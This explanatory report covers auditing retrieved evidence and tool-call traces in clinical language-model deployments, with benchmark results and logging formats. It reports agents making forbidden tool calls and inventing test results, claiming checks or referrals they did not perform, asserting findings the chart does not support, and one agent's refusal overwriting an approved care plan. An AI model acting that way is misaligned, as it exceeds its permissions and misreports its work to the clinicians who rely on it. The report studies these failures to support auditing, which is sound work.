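# Auditing retrieved evidence and tool traces in clinical language model deployments

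## How a clinical language model reaches an answer

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing. Given a question, it produces an answer. Hospitals and clinicians now use such models to summarise a patient's history, find an old test result, look up a guideline or draft a note. Most of these systems also search the medical literature or the patient's electronic health record (EHR), which is the hospital's digital file of notes, laboratory results, medications and orders. Some can also run other programs, such as dose calculators. In this report, an audit examines both the answer and the steps that led to it: which documents the system fetched, what it asked other programs to do, what came back, and whether the answer is based on any of it.

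### One question, followed through

Suppose an older patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The doctor wants to start rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting), and asks the hospital's assistant for the dose.

The US FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the drug set the dose, taken once daily with the evening meal, at 20 mg if the patient's creatinine clearance is above 50 mL/min and 15 mg if it is 50 or below. Most of the difficulty in applying this rule comes from creatinine clearance, which is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter the blood. Sorce, Ciuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient*, point out that the dose thresholds use clearance calculated with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, while kidney specialists stage disease with a different estimate, the eGFR.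 The two estimates disagree most in the oldest patients. *Safety of direct-acting oral anticoagulant (DOAC) prescribing*, an analysis of health records in England, found that fewer patients had a recorded clearance than a recorded eGFR, so a search of the chart may well find the eGFR first, even though it is less suitable for choosing the dose.

This section describes how a deployed system would get from the question to a dose. Most of it follows the design of an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels, which *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes in unusual detail. The direct record query and the calculator come from other systems.

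The doctor opens the assistant from inside the patient's chart. The record software issues an access token, which limits what the assistant can fetch to this patient and to what this doctor may see. The doctor types one sentence, and the Brussels software adds more information to make the prompt, which is the whole text that goes into the model. It adds the date, the hospital's location, and the doctor's name and role, then the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations. Each clinical item includes the date it was recorded. After that come up to 20 documents from the record, cut off at 50,000 characters. The software can also add the ten most recent letters and reports from a regional exchange network.

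This arrangement, in which the system fetches documents or records and the model then writes its answer from them, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For the rivaroxaban question, the Cockcroft–Gault formula needs the patient's age, sex, weight and blood creatinine, but the block of patient data that Griot and colleagues list includes only the first two of these. Weight and creatinine have to come from the 20 documents, if any of them mentions the values, or from a further request.

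A further request takes the form of a tool call, in which the model asks another program to do something. The model can only produce text, so it writes the request and its arguments in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the request and pastes the result into the prompt. In Brussels, the medical literature search works this way. The model writes a query (such as "rivaroxaban atrial fibrillation renal impairment"), a search engine returns matching documents, and a second call to the model picks three from a list of their names. Only those three go into the prompt. The model could leave out a dosing guideline at this point because its title is unhelpful, and the finished answer would not show the omission.

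Record queries can work the same way. In *EHR-MCP* (2025), Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to the record database at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo through purpose-built query tools. The model consistently picked the right tool, and its retrieval was close to perfect on simple tasks but weaker on complex ones. A system like that could request the patient's latest weight and creatinine and pass them to a calculator. Calculators are now common tools in these systems. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) describes an intensive-care system with 12 guidelines and 56 tools, some of which compute standard clinical scores. A clearance calculator takes age, sex, weight and creatinine and returns one number, which looks plausible even when the weight is three years old.

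The model's prompt now contains the question, the patient's details and clearance, and a passage on dosing. The model drafts a reply recommending 15 mg once daily with the evening meal because the clearance is below the threshold, and it cites the label and the laboratory result. The Brussels interface lists the sources consulted with each answer, and the doctor can open them without leaving the record. The doctor reads the reply, may follow a link, and decides whether to prescribe.

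The trace is the logged sequence of prompts, retrieved items, tool calls, tool results and outputs behind that reply. The doctor sees very little of it. In a trace audit, a person or another model examines this log using fixed rules to judge how the system reached its answer.

### Three kinds of system, and what each leaves behind

How much of this an auditor can examine depends on the product.

Literature question-answering tools leave the least to audit. The best-known is OpenEvidence, which is free to verified clinicians in the United States and Canada. The review *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), written for a journal of health librarians, says the tool answers a typed question with a summary of the research and a linked list of references. A reader can check the summary against the references, but doesn't get a list of the papers that the search found and the summary left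 out. The tool also doesn't open the hospital's chart on its own. It can supply the rivaroxaban rule, but it has the patient's clearance only if the doctor types it in or gives the figures for it.

A literature tool can be more open to inspection. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of models that search for clinical evidence, limits the model to about 15 tool calls, requires it to read abstracts before relying on them, and forbids it to cite anything it did not retrieve in the session. If the tool calls are logged, an auditor can check the last rule by comparing the article numbers the model cited with those it retrieved.

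Record search and summary tools work on one patient's chart. The simplest resemble the one in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which selects certain notes and summarises them with a single fixed prompt, leaving few steps to reconstruct. Duke University's Scout searches notes, laboratory results, medications and reports in several rounds. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, explain that every claim in a Scout response carries a citation, and that selecting the citation opens the source note or data point. The software logs each task as one event with one user, one patient, one response and one set of citations, which is a convenient unit for an auditor. Scout does not recommend treatment, so for our patient it could find the creatinine and the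 weight but would leave the dose to the doctor.

According to the Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page, Stanford's record assistant instead places the patient's full record, up to twenty million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), directly into the prompt. This removes the risk that a search misses the crucial note, but it also leaves no search log to narrow down which notes the answer could have come from.

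The third kind is the agent, a language model that chooses its own sequence of searches and tool calls before it answers. Definitions of an agent vary. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review of 557 studies, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted any system that carries out a multistep task towards a goal with at least one mechanism such as planning, tool use or memory. Scout's retrieval also meets that definition, so the boundary between the second and third kinds is not sharp. An agent's path differs from case to case and can't be determined from the design documents, so an audit needs a log that records it.

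*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which agents investigate questions about real, de-identified patient records, using tools for retrieval, computation and policy lookup. The environment logs every call so that others can replay it. The paper uses the word "system" only for the model together with its surrounding software, instructions and tools. Distinguishing the system from the model is useful because the same model may leave a quite different trace with a different search tool.

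General-purpose assistants are moving into this third group. OpenAI offers hospitals a plugin that reads patient charts in Epic, a widely used EHR. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains that a separate plugin searches public sources and has no access to charts. HLTH (2026) reports that those sources include PubMed and the DailyMed collection of drug labels. Together, the two plugins can supply the patient's creatinine and the dosing threshold, the two facts needed for the rivaroxaban question. A reviewer would need the trace to see which plugin supplied which fact, and whether the model used the second plugin at all or produced the threshold from its training.

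### What a score on the answer measures

Most testing of medical models uses answer-level evaluation, which scores only the final output and not the trace, for example by comparing the output with a reference answer or having a clinician rate it. Fan and colleagues found that most studies of medical agents still emphasise task measures such as accuracy, and assess tool selection and the traceability of evidence less consistently.

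Examination questions are the oldest form of evaluation. MedQA, a widely used set, contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, regard such sets as inexpensive tests of factual breadth that expose coarse gaps in knowledge, which seems about right. The Brussels hospital runs MedQA and its own tasks before it updates a model. But an examination question on rivaroxaban would give the patient's clearance, so it would test whether the model can apply the threshold but not whether it can obtain the clearance value, which was the hard part of the real case.

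Rubrics can be used to score free-text answers. In HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for judging a model's replies in health conversations, and a grader checks which criteria each reply meets. For our patient, the criteria might be that the reply gives 15 mg, mentions the evening meal and bases the dose on kidney function. With a rubric, a useful answer can earn credit even if no multiple-choice key would capture it, but the rubric's writers must decide beforehand what a good answer contains.

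That objection comes from Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, who had clinicians judge the answers instead. They showed 149 practising physicians pairs of answers to 620 real questions and asked which answer was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The questions matched each physician's specialty, and the products' names were hidden. OpenEvidence beat three general-purpose models on all five criteria, and on accuracy its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. These results call for some caution because OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. However, a smaller advantage persisted among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and on questions from HealthBench.

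Because the study is careful, it shows the limits of answer-level evaluation well. Two of the five dimensions concern sources, but in the main analysis the physicians saw the answers without their citations and took a median of 127 seconds per rating. On verifiability, two physicians rating the same pair agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 9%, where 100% is perfect agreement). Such a rating records how well sourced an answer looks to a specialist. Somebody still has to open the sources to find out whether they support the answer.

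Answer scores are still necessary, because the answer is what reaches the patient, and a dose can be wrong even after a thorough search. They also allow comparison between products whose makers disclose nothing about how they work, and a hospital can rerun an examination set overnight. Whether they are enough depends on what the system is for. Ye and colleagues sort medical models into levels, from tools that explain what an MRI scan is, through tools that extract and combine information and tools that recommend, to supervised agents that draft an order and queue it for signature. Factual accuracy is most of what one needs to know about tools that only explain. For supervised agents, Ye and colleagues ask for evidence on the safety of tool use and on whether others can audit it.

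### What "intermediate steps" can mean

People who call for checks on a model's intermediate steps may mean any of three things, which the literature does not always distinguish. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, groups tool calls, retrieved information, computations and intermediate artefacts into one "recorded trajectory".

Logged actions are the model's searches and tool calls, with their arguments. For example, the model might query the laboratory table for creatinine, then call the calculator with the patient's weight in kilograms. The surrounding software logs these calls as it runs them. The log is especially valuable as evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's account of its actions.

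Intermediate results are the values that pass from one step to the next, such as the creatinine that the query returned and the clearance that the calculator produced. A correct action can still produce a wrong result, for instance when the query runs as intended but returns a creatinine from before the patient's kidney function declined. *M4Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can derive clinical variables such as severity scores from hospital records, recommends that agents expose their intermediate patient groups and values for inspection. Many systems will not expose them unless someone builds in that feature. If the model does the arithmetic while composing its reply, without writing it out, there may be no clearance figure to inspect.

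Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and some tests grade this written reasoning. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to score from 0 to 5 how substantively the reasoning draws on a list of key clinical evidence. Written reasoning is easy to read and can show where an argument went wrong. But the model generates it the same way it generates the answer, so a sentence such as "I checked the renal function" doesn't prove that any query ran. Sometimes there is no reasoning to read, because the Brussels interface lets doctors switch it off for speed. Chatrath and colleagues score their agents on the logged calls and the evidence that the agent cites, without looking at private reasoning.

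An auditor has three checks to make on the rivaroxaban answer. The first is of the sources, to see whether the system consulted the dosing rule and the patient's current results, and whether the passages it cites support what it wrote. The second is of the steps, meaning the tool calls, their arguments and the values they returned, including which estimate of kidney function the system used for the dose.

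The last check, for stability, requires more than one trace. The auditor repeats the question, or rewords it without changing its meaning, and checks whether the answer stays the same. The same question can retrieve different sources. Martyniuk and McNeil put one query about cervical screening to OpenEvidence's in-depth report feature twice, four weeks apart, and got 13 references the first time and 23 the second. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* measured how consistently several people entering identical prompts received the same articles, on a scale where 100 means complete agreement. OpenEvidence scored 87 and ChatGPT scored 21. A dose has less room to vary than a reading list, but if the second search returns a different three documents, the model is writing from different evidence and the dose may change.

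## What a correct answer can hide

The main reason to check how an assistant reached a correct dose of rivaroxaban is that a shortcut that works for one patient can fail for the next. An answer score counts the lucky case as a success, while a trace audit can find the shortcut before it does any harm. Trace audits can miss errors too, because a system can take every required step and still write down the wrong dose.

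### Right and wrong answers, sound and defective processes

Suppose the patient with atrial fibrillation has a creatinine clearance of 44 mL/min, for which the label's dose is 15 mg. A system with a sound process fetches a recent weight and creatinine, calculates the clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, finds the threshold of 50 mL/min in the label and recommends 15 mg.

A less careful system finds an eGFR of 46 in the chart, treats it as the clearance and also recommends 15 mg. The answer is still right, but the trace contains a process defect, which is a prohibited shortcut or unsupported inference, whether or not the answer is right. The defect did no harm here because both estimates fall below 50. For an 85-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg and has a creatinine of 0.95 mg/dL, the clearance is about 38 and the eGFR about 59, so a system using the same shortcut would recommend 20 mg,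 a third more than the label's dose.

A wrong answer can also follow a sound process. The system might fetch the right values, calculate a clearance of 44, open the right passage of the label, and then recommend 20 mg because it placed 44 on the wrong side of the threshold. An auditor who checked only the searches and the calculation would find nothing wrong.

*PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents that work inside a health record system, records a case in which the answer was wrong and the process was defective. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to manage a patient with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormones that the adrenal glands make. It retrieved the relevant diagnoses, medications and laboratory results, but then took a raised renin level as proof that the glands themselves were diseased. The patient had the secondary form, in which the glands lack the signal to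 work. The agent recommended fludrocortisone, which the secondary form does not call for and which can cause high blood pressure and low potassium. It also wrote that the patient needed an urgent cardiology referral, but never placed the order.

An answer score is the same whether the model reached 15 mg by careful reasoning or by luck. It is also the same for the two failures, although they need different repairs. A misread threshold needs a check on the last step. The adrenal case needs a check on the diagnosis and another that matches every referral in the plan to an order. Nobody would think of the second check without the log.

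The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tested general-purpose agents and calls it "corrupt success" when an agent completes a task by violating rules that a production system would have to enforce.

### Right diagnoses reached through unsafe decisions

During a hospital stay, many steps toward a diagnosis are treatment decisions, which can harm the patient directly. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this could happen. They replayed real admissions to AI systems day by day, releasing test results in the order clinicians could have known them and withholding the clinicians' opinions. At each point, the system had to decide on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home. People with clinical backgrounds then rated the decisions in a sample of 300 replays for potential harm, and senior physicians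 settled wide disagreements between the ratings.

In the cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 55.2% of the replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. The figure was 76.2% for admissions from an American hospital and 39.6% for a set of short teaching cases. These estimates are rough (the 95% interval for the first is 42.9% to 66.9%). No patient received the advice, so the harm is what could have followed if someone had acted on it.

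The most common fault was leaving out something urgent. For example, a system might fail to recommend an antiplatelet drug on the first day but still name the right heart condition at discharge. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest commercial model in the study, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the hospital replays, but 35.2% of those successes included a potentially unsafe decision. The systems also ranked differently on diagnosis than on safety.

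A corrected answer can mislead in the same way. Chen and colleagues tried different kinds of feedback at the first error in 150 replays. Telling the system only that its decision was rejected fixed the error 24.8% of the time, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed it 73.6% of the time. But a new, unrelated unsafe decision followed within two checkpoints in 30.2% of the explained cases, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. A hospital that checked only whether the flagged error was fixed would have missed these new unsafe decisions.

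### How CliniCARE-Bench scores an investigation

The study by Chen and colleagues rates decisions about care. But much of what hospitals want from record-searching agents is investigation of completed charts, such as checking whether staff followed the sepsis protocol or mistakenly left a medication off the discharge list. CliniCARE-Bench, which Chatrath and colleagues released in August 2026, tests this kind of work and scores the investigation as well as the conclusion.

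The patients come from MIMIC-IV, a large research database from one American academic medical centre. Clinicians developed 25 scenarios across 14 specialties, and the team applied each scenario to 30 patients, giving 750 cases. In one scenario, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

The agent must return one of four verdicts, and the CT scenario shows how they differ:

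- **Yes** means that a creatinine value after the scan rose at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline.
- **No** means that the record contains at least two creatinine values from those 48 hours and none of them reached either threshold.
- **Indeterminate: Lack of Data** applies if, for example, nobody measured creatinine after the scan.
- **Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous** applies if the values exist but can't settle the matter, as in a patient on long-term dialysis, for whom the thresholds have no meaning.

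Three AI models that had the full specification voted on the reference verdict for each case, and clinicians checked a sample.

The agent uses logged tools to request records for one patient at a time, run calculations in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and consult a fixed library of guidelines and policies. A restricted database query tool fills gaps in the record tools. The researchers switched off web search, so everything the agent looked up is in the log.

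For each scenario, clinicians also wrote a rubric with two lists. The MUST-DO list contains four to nine actions or checks that a defensible investigation needs. The MUST-NOT list contains three to eight shortcuts and unsupported inferences, such as concluding that a patient had a condition from a billing-type code alone, or treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. Each item carries a weight of 1 or 2. An LLM judge reads the agent's report alongside the log and decides which items apply and which the agent met or violated. If the report describes a check that the log doesn't corroborate, the agent gets no credit for it.

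The process score for one case is then

*S* = max(0, (*D* − *N*) / *T*)

where *D* is the total weight of the MUST-DO items the agent completed, *N* is the total weight of the MUST-NOT items it violated, and *T* is the weight of all the MUST-DO items that apply. Suppose the MUST-DO items are worth 8 points in all, and an agent earns 6 of them but takes one shortcut with a weight of 2. Its score is (6 − 2) / 8, or 50%. The floor of zero matters in practice, because in one scenario the possible penalties add up to more than all the available credit.

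The benchmark's other main measure is defect-free accuracy, the share of cases in which the answer is correct and the trace contains no process defect. A single MUST-NOT violation disqualifies a correct verdict, but skipping a MUST-DO item does not, so an agent that does very little can still pass if its verdict is right. The cirrhosis case below shows why this matters.

### What sixteen systems scored

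Chatrath and colleagues ran sixteen systems once on every case. Ten were commercial models run in their makers' own agent software, and six were models with downloadable weights run in a shared open-source tool. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Defect-free accuracy was lower for every system, by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. The table lists ten of the sixteen systems in order of accuracy, with values in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

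| System | Accuracy | Process score | Defect-free accuracy | Gap | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 71.3 | 4.8 | 38.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 70.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 70.8 | 65.6 | 8.3 | 30.7 | 10.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 64.8 | 8.8 | 42.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 80.0 | 67.5 | 5.7 | 31.3 | 12.0 |
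| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 56.4 | 57.9 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8 | 75.2 | 60.8 | 6.0 | 39.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4 | 65.2 | 56.1 | 10.3 | 52.7 | 12.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9 | 72.5 | 54.7 | 11.2 | 55.3 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 65.9 | 53.1 | 12.3 | 46.0 | 14.0 |

How much the gap varies between systems matters more than its size, because a buyer could still choose by accuracy if every system lost the same five points. Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from seventh place to twelfth among the sixteen because about one in five of its correct verdicts came with a prohibited shortcut, compared with about one in sixteen for GPT-5.5.

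The two measures rank the systems differently, but the difference is easy to overstate. The same two systems lead on both measures, and the same four come last. Some of the swaps in the middle are also too small to trust. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol goes from 0.7 points behind Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.9 points ahead, but the sampling error on a single accuracy score is about 1.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall is much too large for sampling error to explain. GPT-5.5's first place deserves some caution because the same model helped set the reference verdicts and served as the benchmark's main judge.

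GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4-mini are perhaps the most useful pair for a hospital to compare. Both cost about 20 cents a case, and their accuracy differs by only 0.4 points. But Luna's process score is ten points higher, and its defect-free accuracy is almost five points higher. GPT-5.4-mini also made more than twice as many tool calls as Luna in a typical case, so a long log is not evidence of a careful investigation.

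The last two columns of the table report over-commitment and over-abstention. Over-commitment is the share of cases with an indeterminate reference verdict in which the system answered Yes or No. Over-abstention is the share of cases with a definite reference verdict in which the system declined to decide. Every one of the sixteen systems had a higher rate of over-commitment (21.3 to 55.3%) than of over-abstention (7.3 to 16.5%). Over-commitment is the worse error in chart review, because an unfounded Yes may go into a quality report without anyone checking the chart again, whereas a needless "can't tell" takes up some of a reviewer's time.

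Good judgement about when to defer doesn't seem to guarantee a sound process. Gemini 3.1 Pro over-committed the least of all sixteen systems, but it also had the lowest process score and the largest gap. Systems also varied in how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The average difference was about 5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25 or 26 for the three Gemini systems.

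All of these averages depend on the mix of cases. Mean accuracy across the systems was 91.7% in the scenario on whether end-of-life care matched the patient's documented goals, and 37.1% in the one on scoring the severity of pneumonia. Fourteen of the sixteen systems came first or tied for first on at least one scenario. A hospital that wants an agent for one kind of review would learn more from the scenario for that review than from the overall ranking, although 30 cases is a small sample for making that choice.

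The models date from mid-2026 and stronger ones have followed, so the accuracy figures are probably too low for the best systems now available. It is harder to guess whether the gap has narrowed. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.6 Flash was slightly more accurate than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash but had a larger gap, 13.9 points against 11.9. That is only one pair of models, but it is a reason to rerun the process audit on a new model rather than assume that a more accurate model also investigates better.

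### Sixteen systems and one patient with cirrhosis

Chatrath and colleagues describe a case that illustrates these percentages. A patient with cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, came into hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, a confused state that develops when the liver fails to clear toxins from the blood. It usually has a trigger, and the agent had to confirm or rule out the standard ones, including infection. This patient had a moderate amount of fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected, a condition called spontaneous bacterial peritonitis. To check for it, a doctor has to draw off some fluid with a needle and test it.

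The record contains no sign that anyone did so during the admission. The chart can't settle whether the infection was present, so the reference verdict is Indeterminate: Lack of Data.

Thirteen of the sixteen systems gave a definite verdict, twelve Yes and one No, with stated confidence between 78 and 100%. Seven of the thirteen took the same prohibited shortcut, stating that peritonitis had been excluded although there was no fluid result. The seven were Claude Sonnet 5, all three Gemini systems and three of the six open-weight systems. None of the sixteen met the MUST-DO item requiring them to confirm that the main triggers had been investigated.

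GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to a proper investigation. It took no prohibited shortcut, and it was the only system to point out that a likely trigger had gone untested despite good reason to test for it. But it failed to act on that gap when it chose its verdict, and it wrongly answered No with 88% confidence. An auditor who graded only the steps would have rated the investigation highly and missed the wrong answer.

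The three systems with the correct verdict were DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus. The rubric for this scenario has five MUST-DO and four MUST-NOT items, and the judge marked none of them as met for any of the three, so the systems committed no prohibited shortcut but also got no credit for any required check. One system reported 95% confidence and another reported 0%. They may have looked at more than they documented, but a reader of their reports could not tell whether they had considered the evidence before answering "can't tell".

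The benchmark gives these three a process score of zero but counts them as successes in defect-free accuracy, because their verdicts are right and their lists of violations are empty. Defect-free accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often a system was right for good reasons. An auditor also needs the MUST-DO items to check whether the system did the required work.

### Two objections to scoring the process

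Doctors often reach the same sound conclusion in different ways, and a rubric written by one group of clinicians may penalise an approach they didn't think of. A kidney specialist might skip a rubric step because another result had already made it unnecessary. This objection is strongest for the MUST-DO items, because the same rubric applies to all 30 patients in a scenario, although the score leaves out items that don't apply to a case.

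This objection is weaker against the MUST-NOT items, most of which forbid reaching a conclusion without evidence but don't prescribe how to reach it. No matter how an agent works through the cirrhosis chart, it can't rule out peritonitis without testing the fluid. This is a good reason to base the headline measure on violations alone, even though an agent can then avoid violations by doing very little.

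Chen and colleagues addressed the problem by giving the judge rules. The judge must accept clinically defensible alternatives, assess each decision on the evidence available at the time, and not penalise a system for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supported it. A rating of moderate or severe harm requires a credible consequence for that patient, not just disagreement about the diagnosis. These rules also guard against hindsight bias, which is a real danger when the judge already knows how the case ended. They don't remove disagreement between experts. When ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, they agreed only slightly more than chance on which ones carried serious potential harm.

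The other objection is that good process scores may not lead to good results, which would leave little reason to collect them. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) offer the best evidence for this in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*. They used 2,400 real emergency patients with abdominal pain from one of four causes, such as appendicitis, and split diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting laboratory values and naming the disease. They tested eight models on each task and combined the winners into a "Best of Breed" system, in which GPT-4o gathered the information, GPT-4.1 interpreted the laboratory values and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis.

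The assembled system did well on the process measures but badly on diagnosis, getting 67.7% of the test cases right, against 77.4% for the best multi-agent system. In the best system, Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered and interpreted the information and GPT-4o made the diagnosis, largely the reverse of their roles in the assembled system. Across all 34 systems in the study, the main measure of information gathering had practically no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.057).

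These models are now old and all the patients came from one hospital, but the explanation is still instructive. The information-gathering score was the share of guideline-recommended categories the agent covered, divided by the number of tests it ordered, so it rewarded agents that stopped early. In 7.1% of cases the "Best of Breed" system stopped before it had essential information, often a scan. The diagnosing model then tried to order tests itself, which the rules forbade, and made up the results in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the best system.

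The objection is sound for component scores. A hospital can't assume that the best search tool and the best diagnostic model will work when connected. But Bedi and colleagues found the invented test results by reviewing what the finished system had done in all 1,190 test cases, which is much closer to a trace audit than to a component score. Reviewing the steps let them identify the problem that the diagnostic accuracy had indicated.

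For the same reason, neither level of evaluation can replace the other. In the cirrhosis case, six of the thirteen wrong verdicts came from systems that committed no violation and met at least two of the required items, and a process audit alone would have missed most of those six. Scoring only the answers would have given full marks to three systems that documented none of the required checks. A hospital that can do only one should probably begin with the answers, but it will then learn about shortcuts only when one produces a wrong answer.

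### How seldom studies look past the answer

Most published research evaluates only the answers. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of health care RAG systems that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026. Only 47 of the studies (29.9%) assessed the retrieved material separately from the system's answers.

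The review counted grounding, meaning whether the retrieved evidence supports the answer, separately from whether the answer is true. A true answer can have no support in the retrieved documents, as when a model gives the correct rivaroxaban threshold from its training but cites a passage about something else. Forty-one studies (26.1%) evaluated grounding in some form. Only 12 (7.6%) checked whether the cited sources existed and supported the text, and 9 (5.7%) tested what happened when sources contradicted each other.

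Zhao and colleagues point out that if a study scores only the final answer, nobody can tell whether an error began with a failed search, a poor choice among the results or the writing of the answer. Improvements are just as hard to explain. A team may credit its new search engine for a better score that came from a reworded prompt.

Evaluation in live use is rarer still. In 140 of the studies (89.2%), all testing took place offline, away from clinical work. The remaining 17 included a pilot or user study in a realistic workflow, but only two were prospective clinical studies and three covered real-world deployment or post-deployment monitoring. Fan and colleagues describe a similar pattern among medical agents, where most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations and retrospective data.

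If anything, these shares make the field look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues included only studies that reported some kind of evaluation, and their search terms favoured papers that mention topics such as grounding, hallucination and citation correctness.

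## What the trace records and how tool calls are checked

To find the step where an answer went wrong, an auditor needs a log of everything between the question and the reply. According to *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025), hospitals already keep timestamped audit logs of activity in the record system, but those logs do not capture the use of AI models. If the assistant recommends the wrong dose of rivaroxaban, an auditor can confirm from the hospital's log that the doctor had the chart open, but not which creatinine value the model used.

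### What a usable trace contains

Noori and colleagues propose a common format, MedLog, with one record for each time a person or a program calls a model. The record has nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts (such as retrieved passages), outputs, outcomes and feedback. They tried it in four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam, one of which used a language model. An agent may call its model dozens of times for one question, so each record can carry an identifier that links it to the other records from the same run. The software writes the first part of the record when the call starts, so even a failed call leaves a partial record.

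An audit of tool calls needs some of these fields in more detail. The table applies them to the rivaroxaban question.

| What to log | In the rivaroxaban case | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| User and patient | Identifiers for the doctor and the patient, with the time | Whether every fetched item belongs to this patient, and what the chart contained at that moment |
| Model and prompt version | The model's identifier, its settings and the hospital's standing instructions | Which system produced the answer, and which other answers may share its fault |
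| Query | The doctor's sentence and everything the software added to it | What information the model started with |
| Retrieved items | The dosing passage, with the label's revision date | Whether the model had the rule, and whether the rule was current |
| Tool name and arguments | Clearance calculator, with age, weight and creatinine | Whether the model chose a suitable tool and gave it the right values |
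| Tool result | The clearance in mL/min | What the next step had to work with |
| Errors | Timeouts, rejected calls and empty replies | Whether a missing value reflects the chart or a failed query |
| Output | The reply as the model wrote it | Whether the reply matches the steps |
| Later edits | Changes by other software or by the doctor | Where the final wording came from |

The exact model version is hard to establish. A hospital that uses a model over the internet sends a model name with each request and gets a name back. The logger in *LeakBench* (2026), an audit of agents that build clinical prediction models, stores both names and flags any mismatch. Its documentation warns that this does not establish a fixed version, since a provider could change the model and keep the name. The instructions and settings matter too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026)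 describes a bank investigating its mortgage assistant. The bank needs to know which model version was live at the time, which prompt template and settings were active, and which features it had switched on for that group of customers. A hospital would need the same information.

Some cancer guidelines go through several revisions a year, and an auditor who has only the current version can't tell whether the system misread an earlier one. Because of these revisions, Zheng, Chua and colleagues propose in *From Guardrails to Compilers* that clinical agents use packaged guidelines with fixed version numbers, though nobody has yet built their design.

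The log has to connect each tool call with its result. OpenTelemetry, a general standard for software logs, does this with a call identifier. In an example from its *Gen AI* conventions, a request for the weather in Paris and the reply "rainy, 57°F" carry the same identifier. Without such identifiers, an auditor looking at two creatinine queries might not know which value came from which query.

The order of the calls also matters. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that records the turn in which the model issued each call. If the model requested the creatinine and the clearance calculation in the same turn, the creatinine value used in the calculation must have come from somewhere other than that query. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent logs, recommends explicit links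 from each piece of evidence to the tool arguments and claims that depend on it. If a log has no such links, the auditor has to infer them from matching values.

Auditors can easily overlook edits made after a model produces its output. The *Complete escape register catalog* lists faults that developers found, using synthetic patients, in a chain of AI agents that drafts care plans for pharmacists. In one case, when asked to revise a plan, the drafting agent returned a 6,080-character refusal, which overwrote an approved draft of 67,000 characters. Someone who read only the final text would think the agent had never produced a plan. The same system has a program that softens some headings, for instance from "HOLD DIGOXIN" to "DIGOXIN HOLD CONSIDERATION", and logs each change. An auditor who didn't know about this program would blame the model for the vaguer wording.

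An auditor also needs to know which fields the logger never captured. Arora and colleagues warn that software may treat such a field as empty and so score missing evidence as zero. Their library marks the measure as unscored instead. These gaps are likely in practice because MedLog puts retrieved passages in its internal-artifacts field, which is optional, partly to limit storage and the exposure of patient data. A hospital could therefore follow the format and still not know what its search returned, unless it also kept the full text of every prompt.

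### Replay and its limits

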